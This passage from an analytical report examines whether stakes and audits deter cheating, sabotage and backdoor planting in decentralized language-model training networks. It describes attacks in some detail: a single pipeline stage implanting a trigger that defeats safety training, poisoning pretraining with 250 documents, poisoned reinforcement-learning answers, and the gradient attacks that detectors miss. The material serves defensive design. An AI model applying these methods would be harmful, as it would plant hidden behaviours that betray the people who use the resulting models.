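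People who expect such a reward have a reason to open many accounts. The instructions for Gensyn's *RL Swarm* project told anyone running several machines to sign up separately for each one if they wanted the blockchain to record their progress. Signing up took only an email address or a Google login. There may therefore be many more accounts than people, even if no one broke a rule.

There seems to be no public audit of how many people held the 165,000 accounts, and no documented case of mass identity farming among them. The bonus also did not clearly favor it, because Gensyn multiplied each account's purchase by a factor that grew with its participation. Splitting the same work among ten accounts would have given each a smaller factor. But participants who joined before the rules came out might have expected a fixed payment per account.

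*BRN to TRN Airdrop* (Baj, 2025) describes an audit of 185,480 wallets on the test network of the blockchain project t3rn. One group of 1,152 wallets appeared to belong to a single operation, and more than 14,000 wallets, about 7.5% of the total, belonged to groups of ten or more. Smaller groups would add to this figure. The audit is not evidence of Gensyn's rate, which depends on its own rules, but it shows that an unpaid test network can attract organized farming when people expect tokens later.

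### What gaming implies for the chance of detection

A designer can estimate d, the chance that an audit notices bad work, by testing fakes such as zeros, random noise or old results. But paid participants look for fakes that the checks miss, and once someone finds one, others can copy it. The relevant d is therefore the detection rate for the best fake that participants can find, which may be far lower than the average in the designer's tests.

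Suppose a network's checks catch 90% of the fakes its designers tried, but miners find one that the checks catch only 30% of the time. At an audit rate of 5%, the chance of catching a fake, p, falls from 4.5% to 1.5%, and the stake needed to deter cheating rises from 101 to 323.

The reported cases cannot supply a better estimate of d, because operators can write only about gaming they noticed. They also have reasons to publish the problems they believe they have fixed. In one account of the problem, the shopping subnet's miners moved from plain text to ciphers, which suggests that d can change quickly after a network starts paying.

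Reward gaming is a poor guide to how often people try to sabotage a model, because gamers are easier to detect. A gamer has to collect pay, and the Bittensor chain publicly records who received it. The agents with hard-coded answers were easy to find because they were at the top of the leaderboard. A saboteur doesn't need to win anything and can behave like an ordinary, moderately paid peer, or disappear after one attack. The absence of well-documented sabotage is therefore weak evidence that sabotage is rare.

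Frequent gaming also does not show that many people want to ruin models, since most of the tactics above pay off only if the token keeps its value. Operators' reports often do not distinguish gaming from sabotage. For example, the attacks that helped bring down IOTA's first public test could have come from miners trying to raise their pay or from people who wanted the run to fail.

Subnet 9's booby-trapped models fall between the two motives. The miners responsible wanted money, but they got it by deliberately making a model useless to others while it still passed its test. This shows that a participant can hide damage from a score that measures only performance on ordinary text, though the miners were competing with separate models rather than training one in a shared run.

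### When faking costs as much as working

Free riders cheat to save compute, so a check can still deter them without catching every fake, as long as a convincing fake takes as much compute as the real work. In the deterrence condition, this raises c_l, the cost of cheating, until c_h − c_l is close to zero. The table shows the smallest sufficient stake in the running example, at an audit rate of 5% and with no reputation to lose.

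| Cost of the best fake | Stake if audits catch 90% of fakes | Stake if audits catch 30% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 323 |
| 3 | 57 | 190 |
| 5 | 12 | 57 |
| 6 or more | none | none |

Some of the measures above worked this way. Subnet 9's 0.5% margin meant that a miner who copied the leader's model still had to train it until it was noticeably better. Random samples from a huge dataset made memorizing the test harder than learning to predict text. Gauntlet's assigned text forces a copier to do at least some training of its own. These rules work without anyone having to identify a cheat or prove what it did, which matters on a network that cannot take a deposit.

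A check deters reward gaming only if it covers the part of the job that takes the most work. Exact recomputation comes closest for a stage peer, because running the layers is usually the only practical way to produce the right numbers. IOTA currently checks forward activations, so a miner can save computation on the backward pass without affecting its score. Commit-reveal fails for a similar reason on subnets where old scores stay accurate, because a validator can get almost the right answer without doing the work.

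The reply also covers only people who cheat to save compute. Miners who hoarded better models, or sabotaged their published weights to hold back rivals, had already done all the training. They would have done the same however hard Macrocosmos made it to fake the work.

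## Do penalties deter someone who wants to ruin the model?

The subnet 9 miners who booby-trapped their models still wanted tokens, so the network had something to take from them. A saboteur's reward comes from outside the network. Call it G, the value to the attacker of one day of damage. Honesty then pays only if

p × (r + S + V) > c_h − c_l + G,

which is the earlier condition with the saboteur's motive added to the compute that cheating saves. The table gives the minimum stake in the running example, with a 4.5% daily chance of detection, pay of 10, a saving of 5 and no reputation to lose.

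| Outside gain per day (G) | Minimum stake | Stake in days' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 10 |
| 10 | 323 | 32 |
| 100 | 2,323 | 232 |
| 1,000 | 22,323 | 2,232 |

A network's designers don't know G, so they can't tell which row applies. They also can't require the larger deposit only from saboteurs. To deter a rival who would gain 100 from each day of damage, they have to require 2,323 from everyone, including a volunteer with one graphics card.

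### The price of sabotage

For someone who has decided to attack, the penalty is the cost of attacking, and that cost is limited. If each account needs a stake S and a nonrefundable entry fee F, an attacker with n accounts can lose at most n(S + F), whatever damage they do. With a stake of 101 and the fee of 20 used earlier, an attacker risks 121 per account.

The average cost of sabotage is much lower. Suppose one account sends false numbers every day for 20 days. The chance that no audit catches it is 0.955²⁰, or about 0.40, so it loses its stake 60% of the time, an average loss of 61. Until an audit catches it, the network pays it 10 a day for work that costs 1 to fake. Its average profit over the 20 days is 54, before the entry fee. An honest peer would have made 80, so the saboteur gives up 26 in profit to corrupt the run for about 13 days. An attacker who sends false numbers for one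 day and then withdraws the stake loses less than 5 on average.

A 40-day run with 35 peers at 10 a day costs the network 14,000, which is 116 times the most that one account can lose. The stake is so small because the earlier calculation based it on the 5 a day that one free rider saves. The harm a saboteur can do depends on the size of the whole run, and a peer at stage 4 handles a fifth of the run's batches.

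A single attacker may not be enough to ruin the model. In the experiment by Dolatabadi and colleagues that ended with the model guessing at random, attackers held 32 of the 128 machines. At 121 per account, an attacker could cause the same failure by risking about 3,900, which is under 8% of the 51,200 that a 40-day run with 128 peers would cost the network.

### Who would pay it?

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) proposed a model with three kinds of participant for systems that nobody fully controls. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when breaking them would benefit them. Rational participants break the rules when that benefits them. Byzantine participants may do anything, either because someone is attacking or because a machine is broken or misconfigured. *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Martin, Aiyer and colleagues),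 which applied the model to a shared backup service, defines Byzantine behavior as breaking the rules for any reason other than the participant's own benefit.

Pluralis' volunteers come closest to the altruistic type, free riders and reward gamers are rational, and the saboteur is Byzantine. A designer has to make the system keep working despite a limited number of Byzantine participants, rather than try to change their minds. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved a condition that, for seven stages of 50 peers, allows about 85 malicious accounts.

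Penalties help keep the number of dishonest peers under that limit. Free riders count toward it along with saboteurs, because comparing peers' results doesn't reveal why a result is false. With 60 saboteurs among the 350 peers, every stage very probably keeps its honest majority. If weak penalties also tempt 30 rational peers to fake their work, there are 90 dishonest peers and the guarantee no longer holds. So a stake that deters only free riders still gives some protection against saboteurs.

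Some attackers fall between rational and Byzantine. In 2007, the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described covert adversaries, who will cheat if they can get away with it but do not want to be caught. A protocol that is secure against them must catch a cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor, which can be well below 1. A 4.5% daily chance of detection adds up to 84% over a 40-day run.

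A known company that contributed machines under its own name would probably be a covert adversary, meaning it would cheat only if it expected not to be caught. If someone proved that it had poisoned a competitor's model, it could lose customers and face a lawsuit, and these losses would far exceed any deposit. But the proof would have to convince outsiders, and a suspicious statistic would not be enough, though a signed result that doesn't match when recomputed might be. The proof would also have to identify the company. On a permissionless network, an audit identifies only an account, so the same company could take part through anonymous accounts and lose only their stakes if caught.

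A state could easily afford the stakes and might not care about exposure. A vandal acting alone probably cares less about exposure but has little money, so a deposit worth a month's honest profit could keep them out. Stakes therefore work best against the poorest saboteurs, who could also do the least damage.

### Profit from a falling token

An attacker can also make money from the damage. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, named an attack meant to destroy a currency the Goldfinger attack, after the film villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own becomes more valuable. They give three possible motives: a government may want to stop illegal trade, a protest movement may object to the currency, and a speculator may have bet on a fall in its price.

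In Kroll and colleagues' model, an attacker gains A from destroying a currency that its holders value at B. The holders choose a mining reward C, and ordinary miners compete for it until they spend C on mining, so the attacker has to spend more than C. If A is greater than B, the holders can't justify a reward large enough to stop the attack. If A is smaller than B, they can set the reward equal to A and the currency survives. The researchers describe this as a tax needed to keep the currency alive.

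The tax may fail when the holders don't know A. Suppose they value the currency at 14,000 and think A is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 28,000. Their best choice is a reward of 7,000, and the currency survives only a quarter of the time.

A training network gets less protection for its money than Bitcoin does, because a saboteur needs only a place at one stage of the pipeline, while an attacker on Bitcoin has to spend more than all the honest miners together. The network in the running example pays its peers 350 a day, but an attack on it still costs only 121 for each account.

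*SoK: Security Analysis of Blockchain-based Cryptocurrency* (2025) sets out how a speculator would profit. The attacker borrows tokens, sells them, attacks the network, waits for the price to fall, and then buys the tokens back at the lower price to return them. If the attacker also holds tokens of their own, for example because the attack requires a stake, those lose value too. The result is

profit = (price before − price after) × (tokens borrowed − tokens owned).

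An attacker who has borrowed and sold more tokens than they own can profit if the price falls. Suppose a saboteur expects to lose one account worth 121 and thinks the token will fall by 15%. Borrowing and selling tokens worth 807 would cover the loss. Selling 5,000 worth would gain 750, for a net profit of 629. The profit grows with the amount sold, while the penalty stays at 121.

The main limit is therefore how much an attacker can bet, and people disagree about that amount. Kroll and colleagues thought in 2013 that nobody could bet enough against Bitcoin to justify an attack. DSHR's Blog (2025) relays an argument by Farokhnia and Goharshady that this has changed, because the yearly trade in Bitcoin derivatives is over a thousand times the cost of the hardware an attacker would need.

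However, trading volume overstates how much an attacker could bet. A large bet against the token needs people willing to take the other side, pushes the price down before the attack begins, and pays only if the exchange honors it after a crash that looks deliberate. But an attacker on a training network needs a much smaller bet than an attacker on Bitcoin. FXStreet's *Bittensor Price Forecast* (2026) put open interest in TAO futures, the total value of outstanding contracts, at nearly $400 million in mid-April. A $1 million bet would be about 0.25% of that, and a 15% fall would earn it $150,000.

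### Does the price fall after an attack?

A case from 2025 suggests that disruption alone may not be enough. Qubic, another blockchain project, directed its miners at Monero, a privacy-focused currency, and advertised the campaign as a 51% takeover. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reconstructs the campaign. Qubic averaged 23% of the blocks and never held a lasting majority. It withheld some of its blocks and released them later, which wasted other miners' work and caused the network to rewrite more of its recent history.

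Qubic earned 11,045 blocks in the periods that Lee and Kim studied, 4.0% fewer than it would have earned by mining honestly. That was a small loss for disrupting a rival for weeks. Yet between August 1 and October 17, Monero's price fell by only 1.0%, while the price of Qubic's own token fell by 43%. Monero's price ranged from $236 to $343 in that period, so a speculator with good timing could have profited, but could not have relied on the attack to lower the price. Lee and Kim note that Qubic may have valued the publicity.

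Bittensor's largest recent shock came from a training company's departure, not from sabotage. Covenant AI, which had trained the 72-billion-parameter model, announced on April 9, 2026 that it was leaving. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), founder Sam Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network presented as having no controller, and of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, recovered to $294, and was near $252 five days later.

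CryptoSlate's *Bittensor sheds $900 million in market value as key AI developer exits* reports that Steeves denied being able to suspend the emissions. It also reports a 27% fall in TAO, but the prices it gives, the same $338 and $285, amount to a 16% fall. Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, puts the fall at 24% within hours.

The tokens of Covenant's three subnets fell further, by as much as 40% almost at once according to Gaspar, because Covenant sold all its holdings. CryptoSlate reports that before the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, or over $12 million at the price before the fall. The sale makes it hard to tell how much of the fall came from the news. Gaspar, whose business benefits from interest in Bittensor, notes that only four of the 128 subnets had enough liquidity to absorb a $1 million trade with a price change of 2% or less.

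Covenant's departure shows that a single event can cut the price of the network's main token by 15% in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence of how a ruined model would affect the price, because Covenant ran three of the 15 largest subnets and investors had reason to fear that other successful teams would follow it. A failed training run would be smaller news, unless the run was the main reason people held the subnet's token.

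In response, Steeves proposed that subnet owners lock up tokens to keep their ownership, so that investors would see in advance if an owner was preparing to sell. Gaspar doubts that this would be enough, since an owner could sell the locked tokens privately. The lock-up would also not deter a saboteur who has never owned a subnet.

### A falling price shrinks every stake

When a token's price falls, all deposits held in it lose value. If the token in the running example falls by 15%, a stake of 101 is worth 86 and a day's pay is worth 8.5, while electricity costs the same as before. The expected loss from cheating is then 0.045 × (8.5 + 86), or about 4.3, which is less than the 5 that a free rider saves. Cheating becomes profitable for peers who had nothing to do with the attack, unless the network raises the chance of detection to about 5.3% or requires a stake of more tokens.

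A 40% fall would reduce the day's pay to 6, the cost of honest work, so honest peers' only reasons to stay would be loyalty or the hope of a recovery. Bittensor's miner collateral is especially exposed to such a fall because miners lock it in the subnet's own token.

A fall in the token's price is an unreliable deterrent, though stakes are often defended on the grounds that an attacker who holds them would share the loss. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) calls this "scorched earth" punishment, since it hurts honest holders as much as the attacker, and notes that there is little evidence that attacks cause lasting price falls. It also fails to deter an attacker who has bet on the fall, because the bet pays for the loss on the stake.

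Budish and colleagues would prefer a protocol that takes only the attacker's deposit. On a blockchain, honest participants must get proof of who broke the rules before the attacker can sell their stake, and must then agree on a new record of who owns what. They prove that a protocol can achieve this if messages arrive within a known time, honest holders are always active, and the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake. If message delays have no known limit, an attacker with a third of the stake can sell before being punished.

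These theorems concern agreement on a ledger, but a training network must also catch a saboteur before it withdraws its stake. A saboteur whose false numbers do visible damage only after a week can withdraw on the second day. The network could hold withdrawn stakes for a few weeks, as Ethereum does for a shorter time, but this would help only if it could still audit old work, so peers would have to keep their records for as long.

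### When the culprits control the penalty

*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) questions whether stakes deter groups when the stakeholders themselves carry out the punishment. Many blockchains slash a validator who signs two conflicting blocks, but the slashing takes effect only once the validators have put it into a finalized block. The usual argument for deterrence is that nobody will test whether others want to join an attack, because doing so requires a conflicting signature, which costs them their stake.

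Chung and Liu-Zhang show how attackers can find accomplices at no risk. Validators who are willing to attack register in a public contract. Registering requires no conflicting signature, so it gives no grounds for slashing. When registration closes, the contract adds up their voting power. If the total is too small, they all go back to honest work without losing anything. If it is large enough to control which transactions the chain accepts, they attack, block every slashing transaction, and withdraw their stakes. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that this strategy is stable for any positive gain, however small compared with the stakes.

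A reward for informers does not break up the group if each member first posts a deposit that it loses when anyone in the group is slashed. This construction is idealized and ignores the harm that a price fall does to the attackers' own tokens. The group also needs more power than it would for the attack alone.

In a training network, the danger depends on who decides whether a peer cheated. If peers or validators settle disputes by vote, a group that controls the vote can clear its own members. The operators of IOTA and Pluralis can remove a peer without asking the others, so a coalition of peers can't block its own expulsion. But everyone has to trust the operator. Chung and Liu-Zhang likewise conclude that enforcement from outside the protocol may be the only effective remedy.

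### Why slow audits fail

A free rider has to cheat for a long time to gain much, so even infrequent audits have time to catch it, but a saboteur may need only minutes to ruin the model. An audit with a 4.5% daily chance of catching a cheat takes 22 days on average. Pluralis' 2026 run completed about 70 training steps an hour, which would be about 37,000 steps in that time. The experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues lasted only 5,000 steps.

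A network could instead audit a random 5% of steps for the same amount of computing. It would take about 22 steps, or 19 minutes, to catch a peer that falsified every step. But a peer that attacked for only five steps would escape 79% of the time, so Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks.

The SENTINEL method checks every output without repeating any work. Trusted programs called verifiers sit between the stages. Each keeps a running average of the activations that a stage sends, and a similar average of the activation gradients. At every step, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the new outputs. The verifier measures how far each peer's output is from the average in four ways, such as the share of numbers whose sign differs from the average's. It raises an alarm if any distance is far outside the range recently seen from honest peers. The first 1,000 steps use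 only honest peers, to set that range.

After an alarm, the verifier signals the verifiers downstream to attribute later anomalies in that batch to the peer that triggered it, so that honest peers aren't blamed. In the backward pass, it sends the stored average in place of a real gradient. Training continues, and the attacker sees no sign of the change.

The table shows a selection of the results for the model with 0.6 billion parameters. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

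| Attack | Attackers caught | Steps until ban | Final loss with detector | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 92% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 79% | 230 | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Signs of 1% of gradients flipped | 0% | never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

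At 70 steps an hour, 6.5 steps take under six minutes and 230 steps take over three hours. The detector also caught attackers who knew how it worked and tried to gradually shift its average. It still worked when up to 60% of the attackers coordinated, but above that it flagged many more honest peers as attackers.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if more than half the peers at every stage are honest, attackers who avoid detection by staying below the alarm threshold can move the final model only a limited distance from where training would have settled. This limit is proportional to the threshold. Consistent with this, the strongest attacks in their experiments were the easiest to catch.

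The theorem's limit on the damage is not zero, though. Undetected sign-flipping raised the loss by 0.17, which means a perplexity about 19% higher, with only a quarter of the attackers active at a time. The run did not collapse, but a rival who only wanted a worse model would have got one without losing any stake. The theorem also covers only the loss on ordinary text, which a hidden behavior may leave unchanged.

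The detector is better suited to removing peers than to fining them. In a test with several attacks at once, where three of every eight peers were attackers, about one in six of the peers it flagged were honest. Being removed is a nuisance for an honest peer, but losing its stake would cost it 25 days' profit. The verifiers also need somewhere else to run, because Dolatabadi and colleagues meant to add them to the relay programs that Pluralis has since dropped.

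### What penalties can still do

Stakes limit how many accounts an attacker can afford. Seven stages of 50 peers can tolerate 85 malicious accounts, and to exceed that number an attacker would have to put up over 10,000 in stakes and fees, at 121 per account. If accounts were free, the attacker would need only the machines. The limit matters most against someone trying to outvote the honest peers at a stage, since an attacker who only wants to do damage doesn't need a majority.

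Banning an account limits how long it can do harm, and fast detection makes the attacker pay far more per hour of sabotage for the same stake. With daily audits, an account lasts 22 days on average, so the attacker pays 121 for 533 hours of sabotage, or about 0.23 an hour. If a detector bans the account after 6.5 steps, the attacker pays 1,300 an hour. Making new accounts wait before they start work also helps. With that detector and the half-day wait that Pluralis' newcomers faced, an attacker using one account at a time would be active for less than 1% of the run.

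The network can use a seized stake to pay for repeating the spoiled work. Chung and Liu-Zhang mention a related design, StakeSure, that compensates insured users out of slashed stakes. In the running example, the stake of 101 would pay all 35 peers for about seven hours. If the peers have saved a checkpoint from before the attack, they can resume training from it. Repeating three hours of training would cost 44, which the stake would cover. Repeating a whole day would cost 350, and the network would have to pay the remaining 249.

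Restoring a checkpoint works only if the network knows when the attack began. A peer that sends zeros causes an obvious jump in the loss, but an attack too subtle to set off an alarm has no clear starting date, and a checkpoint from the week before may already be contaminated. A saboteur could also trigger restorations deliberately. With 100 accounts used one after another, each forcing the network to discard three hours of work, an attacker could delay the run by more than 12 days for at most 12,100. The seized stakes would easily pay for repeating the work, but the run would still be delayed, and a rival that wanted to release its own model first might think the delay worth the money.

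Lu and colleagues propose a way to avoid the restart. Each stage repeats the previous stage's work to detect false outputs within the same training step. The pipeline then skips the dishonest stage for that step, and in their tests the model still converged. A network with five copies of each stage could instead send the batch to another copy. The repeated work uses about half the network's capacity, but a saboteur who faced this check would lose its stake and spoil only one batch.

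## Do penalties deter someone who wants to plant a hidden behavior?

Someone who plants a backdoor needs the model to turn out well, unlike a saboteur, who is satisfied if the run fails. Such a peer can do nearly all its work honestly and get paid for it. In the running example, a peer that tampers with its layers on one day of a 40-day run earns about as much profit as an honest peer (160) and gets its deposit back at the end.

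The attacker does have one weakness that the saboteur lacks. If the network catches the tampering before release, the operators can restore an earlier checkpoint and the attack is worth nothing. Let H be the value of a successful backdoor to the attacker and P the chance that the network catches it in time. Honesty then pays if

P × (r + S + V) > (1 − P) × H.

The table gives the minimum stake against an attacker for whom success is worth 1,000, or 100 days' pay, with no reputation to lose.

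| Chance of catching the attack (P) | Minimum stake |
|---|---|
| 90% | 101 |
| 50% | 990 |
| 4.5% | 21,212 |
| 0.5% | 198,990 |

If the probability of detection, P, is 90%, the stake that deters a free rider is also enough to deter this attacker. If P is 4.5%, deterrence would require the attacker to stake almost six years' pay. P depends mainly on whether the network's checks measure what the attacker changed, and most of them measure how the model handles ordinary text.

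### A backdoor from one stage

Ersoy and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to stage peers. They split a language model with a billion parameters into four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled only the second stage and saw neither the text nor the model's answers. While the pipeline fine-tuned the model on finance questions, the attacker altered the weights of its own layers.

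After ordinary fine-tuning, the model responded safely to about 80% of harmful test requests. After the attack, it responded safely to 6% of those containing the trigger word. The validation loss stayed close to that of a clean run throughout. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training, and the trigger still worked on about 60% of harmful requests. A cruder version of the attack stopped working after the same training.

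Earlier attacks from a single stage, like the sign-flipping in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), were much easier to notice because they raised the loss.

The result may not carry over to a large run among strangers. Each stage had only one machine, so the attacker's weights were never averaged with those of honest peers holding the same layers. The fine-tuning also started from a public model, which let the attacker prepare in advance. A run that starts from random weights, like Pluralis-8B, has no such model to prepare with, and there seems to be no published case of a backdoor planted from one stage during pretraining.

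IOTA's current checks would probably miss a similar attack, because they test whether forward activations look plausible, and a layer altered in this way behaves almost normally on ordinary text. CLASP's method of ranking miners by the average loss on their routes would fail for the same reason. The detector by Dolatabadi and colleagues might do better because it inspects gradients as well, but it also looks for unusual outputs on ordinary batches.

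Checks on finished models have the same limitation. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes AI agents secretly call outside programs. Standard benchmarks did not detect it, but three other methods did: watching the agent's calls, sampling its output with unusually high randomness, and comparing its weights with those of a clean reference model. The last method requires the defender to train the reference model, which for a network that pretrains from scratch would mean repeating the whole run on trusted machines.

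### When the peer departs from the computation

In the Ersoy experiment, the attacker's weights were not what training on the activations and gradients it received would have produced. If a second machine repeated the interval exactly, as in Gensyn's Verde, it would get different weights, even if the loss looked normal. The network would then have grounds to take the attacker's stake.

Approximate re-runs, like those of IOTA's 2025 validators, catch tampering less reliably than exact ones. If tampering shifted a miner's activations by 1% of their magnitude in a perpendicular direction, their cosine similarity to the correct activations would still be 0.99995. A threshold strict enough to catch that might also flag honest miners.

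Even exact checks catch only tampering in the intervals they cover, so an attacker that tampers within a single interval escapes a one-in-20 check 95% of the time. It is much more likely to be caught if it has to tamper repeatedly. With a 4.5% chance of detection on each occasion, 50 separately audited occasions give a 90% chance of catching it, and the ordinary stake of 101 is then enough to deter it.

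Deterrence therefore depends mainly on how often an attacker must tamper, and averaging should raise that number. In Pluralis-8B, about 16 machines held copies of each middle stage. Avraham and colleagues report that these machines averaged a rotating 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so covering all the weights took 400 steps, or nearly six hours. If one machine changed its copy, each of the others would take in roughly a sixteenth of the change.

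But a single participant can also spread a backdoor to others through shared weights. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), 16 machines fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model and exchanged adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. One machine was an attacker, whose trigger made the model refuse requests. By the last round, the worst-affected honest machine refused up to 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% in a run with no attacker. Each machine held the whole model, so the experiment doesn't show that a peer holding only one stage could do the same.

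Honest training may also wear a backdoor away. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, consider a model owner who gives each training step to one randomly chosen outsider. An attacker needs some number of poisoned steps, τ, to plant the behavior, and gets a turn with probability p. If honest steps leave its partial progress intact, it needs τ/p steps on average. If each honest step wipes out that progress, it needs τ turns in a row, which takes

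(1 − p^τ) / ((1 − p) × p^τ)

steps on average. For an attacker with a fifth of the turns who needs ten poisoned steps, that is 50 steps in one case and about 12 million in the other.

Seddik and colleagues combined random scheduling with penalties for trainers the owner caught, and checked only 10% of the steps. In their experiments, this strongly suppressed backdoors without making the model worse. But their trainers take turns updating the whole model, while a stage peer works on its own copy continuously, without waiting to be chosen.

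The defense also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. Otherwise the attacker could plant the backdoor in the last few steps, leaving no honest training to wear it away. The end of the Pluralis-8B run happened to be hard to predict, since the learning-rate schedule covered 154,900 steps and the run stopped after about 60,000. An operator could also finish a run on its own machines, much as Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps alone. Neither an unpredictable end nor a private finish would help against a backdoor that survives further training, like the one that still worked 60% of the time after safety training.

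### When the computation is correct and the text is poisoned

A model can also pick up a hidden behavior from its training text while every peer computes exactly as instructed. Re-running the computation then reproduces the same weights, so the network finds no misconduct and has no grounds to slash anyone's stake.

A backdoor can require very little poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

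The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. They contained about 420,000 tokens, which Pluralis-8B would have processed in about two and a half seconds at its usual speed.

Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this way would survive realistic safety training. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

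These results concern whoever controls the text. Most stage peers never see it, and the exceptions are at the ends of the pipeline.

In the 2025 IOTA design by Quinque and colleagues, first-stage miners read the dataset and convert it into tokens. A dishonest first-stage miner could substitute its own text. If the network had assigned it a particular passage, the substitution would violate its instructions, and a validator could detect it by comparing the two texts, without running any of the model's layers. If the attacker put 250 poisoned documents in 250 different passages and validators checked 1% of all passages at random, the validators would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Packing the documents into fewer passages would lower that chance.

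The check works only if the validator gets its copy of the text from the dataset, not from the miner. The miners at the last stage also need an independent copy, because they compare the model's predictions with the real text. If they had one, a substituted passage would produce a high loss. The scoring rules that Macrocosmos published in August 2026 mention checks on activations but none on the text.

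Outsiders could not choose the training text in Pluralis-8B. Pluralis' own relay programs fed in the text from 10,080 shuffled portions of FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, and outsiders held only middle stages. This protected the run against poisoned text from its contributors, but the dataset consists of pages from the public web. Someone who got poisoned pages into it would not need to join the network or post a stake, so only filtering the text could stop them.

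In Verde, the client that orders the job specifies the data. The providers can prove that they trained on it faithfully, poison included.

### Answers that earn full marks

Networks that train by reinforcement learning have a similar problem with their rewards. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, two of whom worked at Gensyn, studied groups of machines that answer the same kinds of questions and share their answers. Each machine holds a complete model, as in Gensyn's RL Swarm, and adjusts it toward the answers that scored well.

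The scoring rule checks only an answer's format and final result, so an attacker can collect the full reward for a correct solution with something extra in the reasoning. In the main experiments, one machine in four was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 rounds, nearly all the honest models' answers contained a phrase the attacker had inserted. Another attack made the models write that 2 + 2 = 5 about 90% of the time, and a third made more than half of their programs load a software library that the attacker might control.

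Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses. The first checks whether the shared model could plausibly have produced each word of an answer. It stopped the inserted phrase and the library, but not the false sum, because a model can plausibly write a wrong number. The second uses another AI model as a judge. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and the models unlearned the false sum after about 50 rounds. Neither defense stopped a fourth attack that made correct answers needlessly long. If all machines ran the same model with reproducible software and published their random seeds, another machine could regenerate each answer exactly, but they left this to future work.

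The judge was much better suited to filtering answers than to deciding who should lose a stake. It accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers in two sets of tests, but also rejected about a quarter of the honest, high-quality ones. Discarding a good answer wastes only a little work, but taking a deposit each time would soon ruin every honest participant.

### Holding the stake after release

The timing of a penalty also matters in the library attack. The library could behave properly until after the model's release, then turn harmful when the attacker updates it. By then, a network that returns stakes at the end of a run would have no stake left to take. Bittensor's miner collateral would be released even sooner, since it unlocks as the miner earns.

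A network could keep stakes locked for a year after release. If money could otherwise earn 10% a year, locking a stake of 101 would cost an honest peer about 10, out of a profit of 160 for the run. Locking 21,212, the stake needed when P is 4.5%, would cost it about 2,120 a year, or 13 times its profit. Honest peers would also be exposed to changes in the token's price during that year.

Late detection also deters less than early detection, because the attacker may already have used the backdoor. Catching the attacker then no longer cancels the gain, so the condition becomes roughly P × S > H. If the chance of catching the attacker after release were 50%, the stake would have to be 2,000 instead of 990.

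An attacker who alone knows the trigger can leave the backdoor unused until the lock-up ends. The best argument for a long lock-up is that the model may be obsolete by then, which reduces H. A network whose models stay useful for a year could reasonably lock stakes for a year, but that would do little against an attacker who expects people to build later models from the backdoored one.

Withholding pay avoids the need for a large deposit. A peer that earned 10 a day for 40 days would have 400 at risk, but it would have spent 240 on computing and received nothing in that time. Many people with one graphics card could not afford that. If P is 4.5%, the withheld pay deters only attackers who value success at less than about 19. If P is 90%, it deters those who value success at up to 3,600. Ownership shares of the kind Pluralis envisions could also be put at risk if the network could cancel them.

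### Finding the peer responsible

A stake deters this attack only if somebody can later prove which peer planted the behavior. Suppose a researcher discovers a trigger in a model like Pluralis-8B a year after its release. The run saved about 120 checkpoints, one every 500 steps. If Pluralis kept them all and the behavior appeared suddenly, the researcher could run a binary search over the checkpoints and, with seven tests, narrow the behavior's origin to about seven hours of training.

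The next task would be to find which stage carried the change. Replacing one stage at a time with its version from the earlier checkpoint might show this, although the other stages may have adapted to the change. Pluralis' monitoring kept a history of which machines were present, so it would identify the dozen or so outsiders at that stage.

Investigators probably couldn't trace the change any further. Unless someone stored each machine's contribution, the averaged weights don't show which one introduced the change. The network could fine all 12, but 11 of them would be innocent. A behavior that built up gradually would be even harder to trace, because contributors came and went throughout the run.

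Records of which machines handled each batch, such as CLASP's, would not identify the peer that tampered, because each batch passes through one peer at every stage and its loss does not show which of them did.

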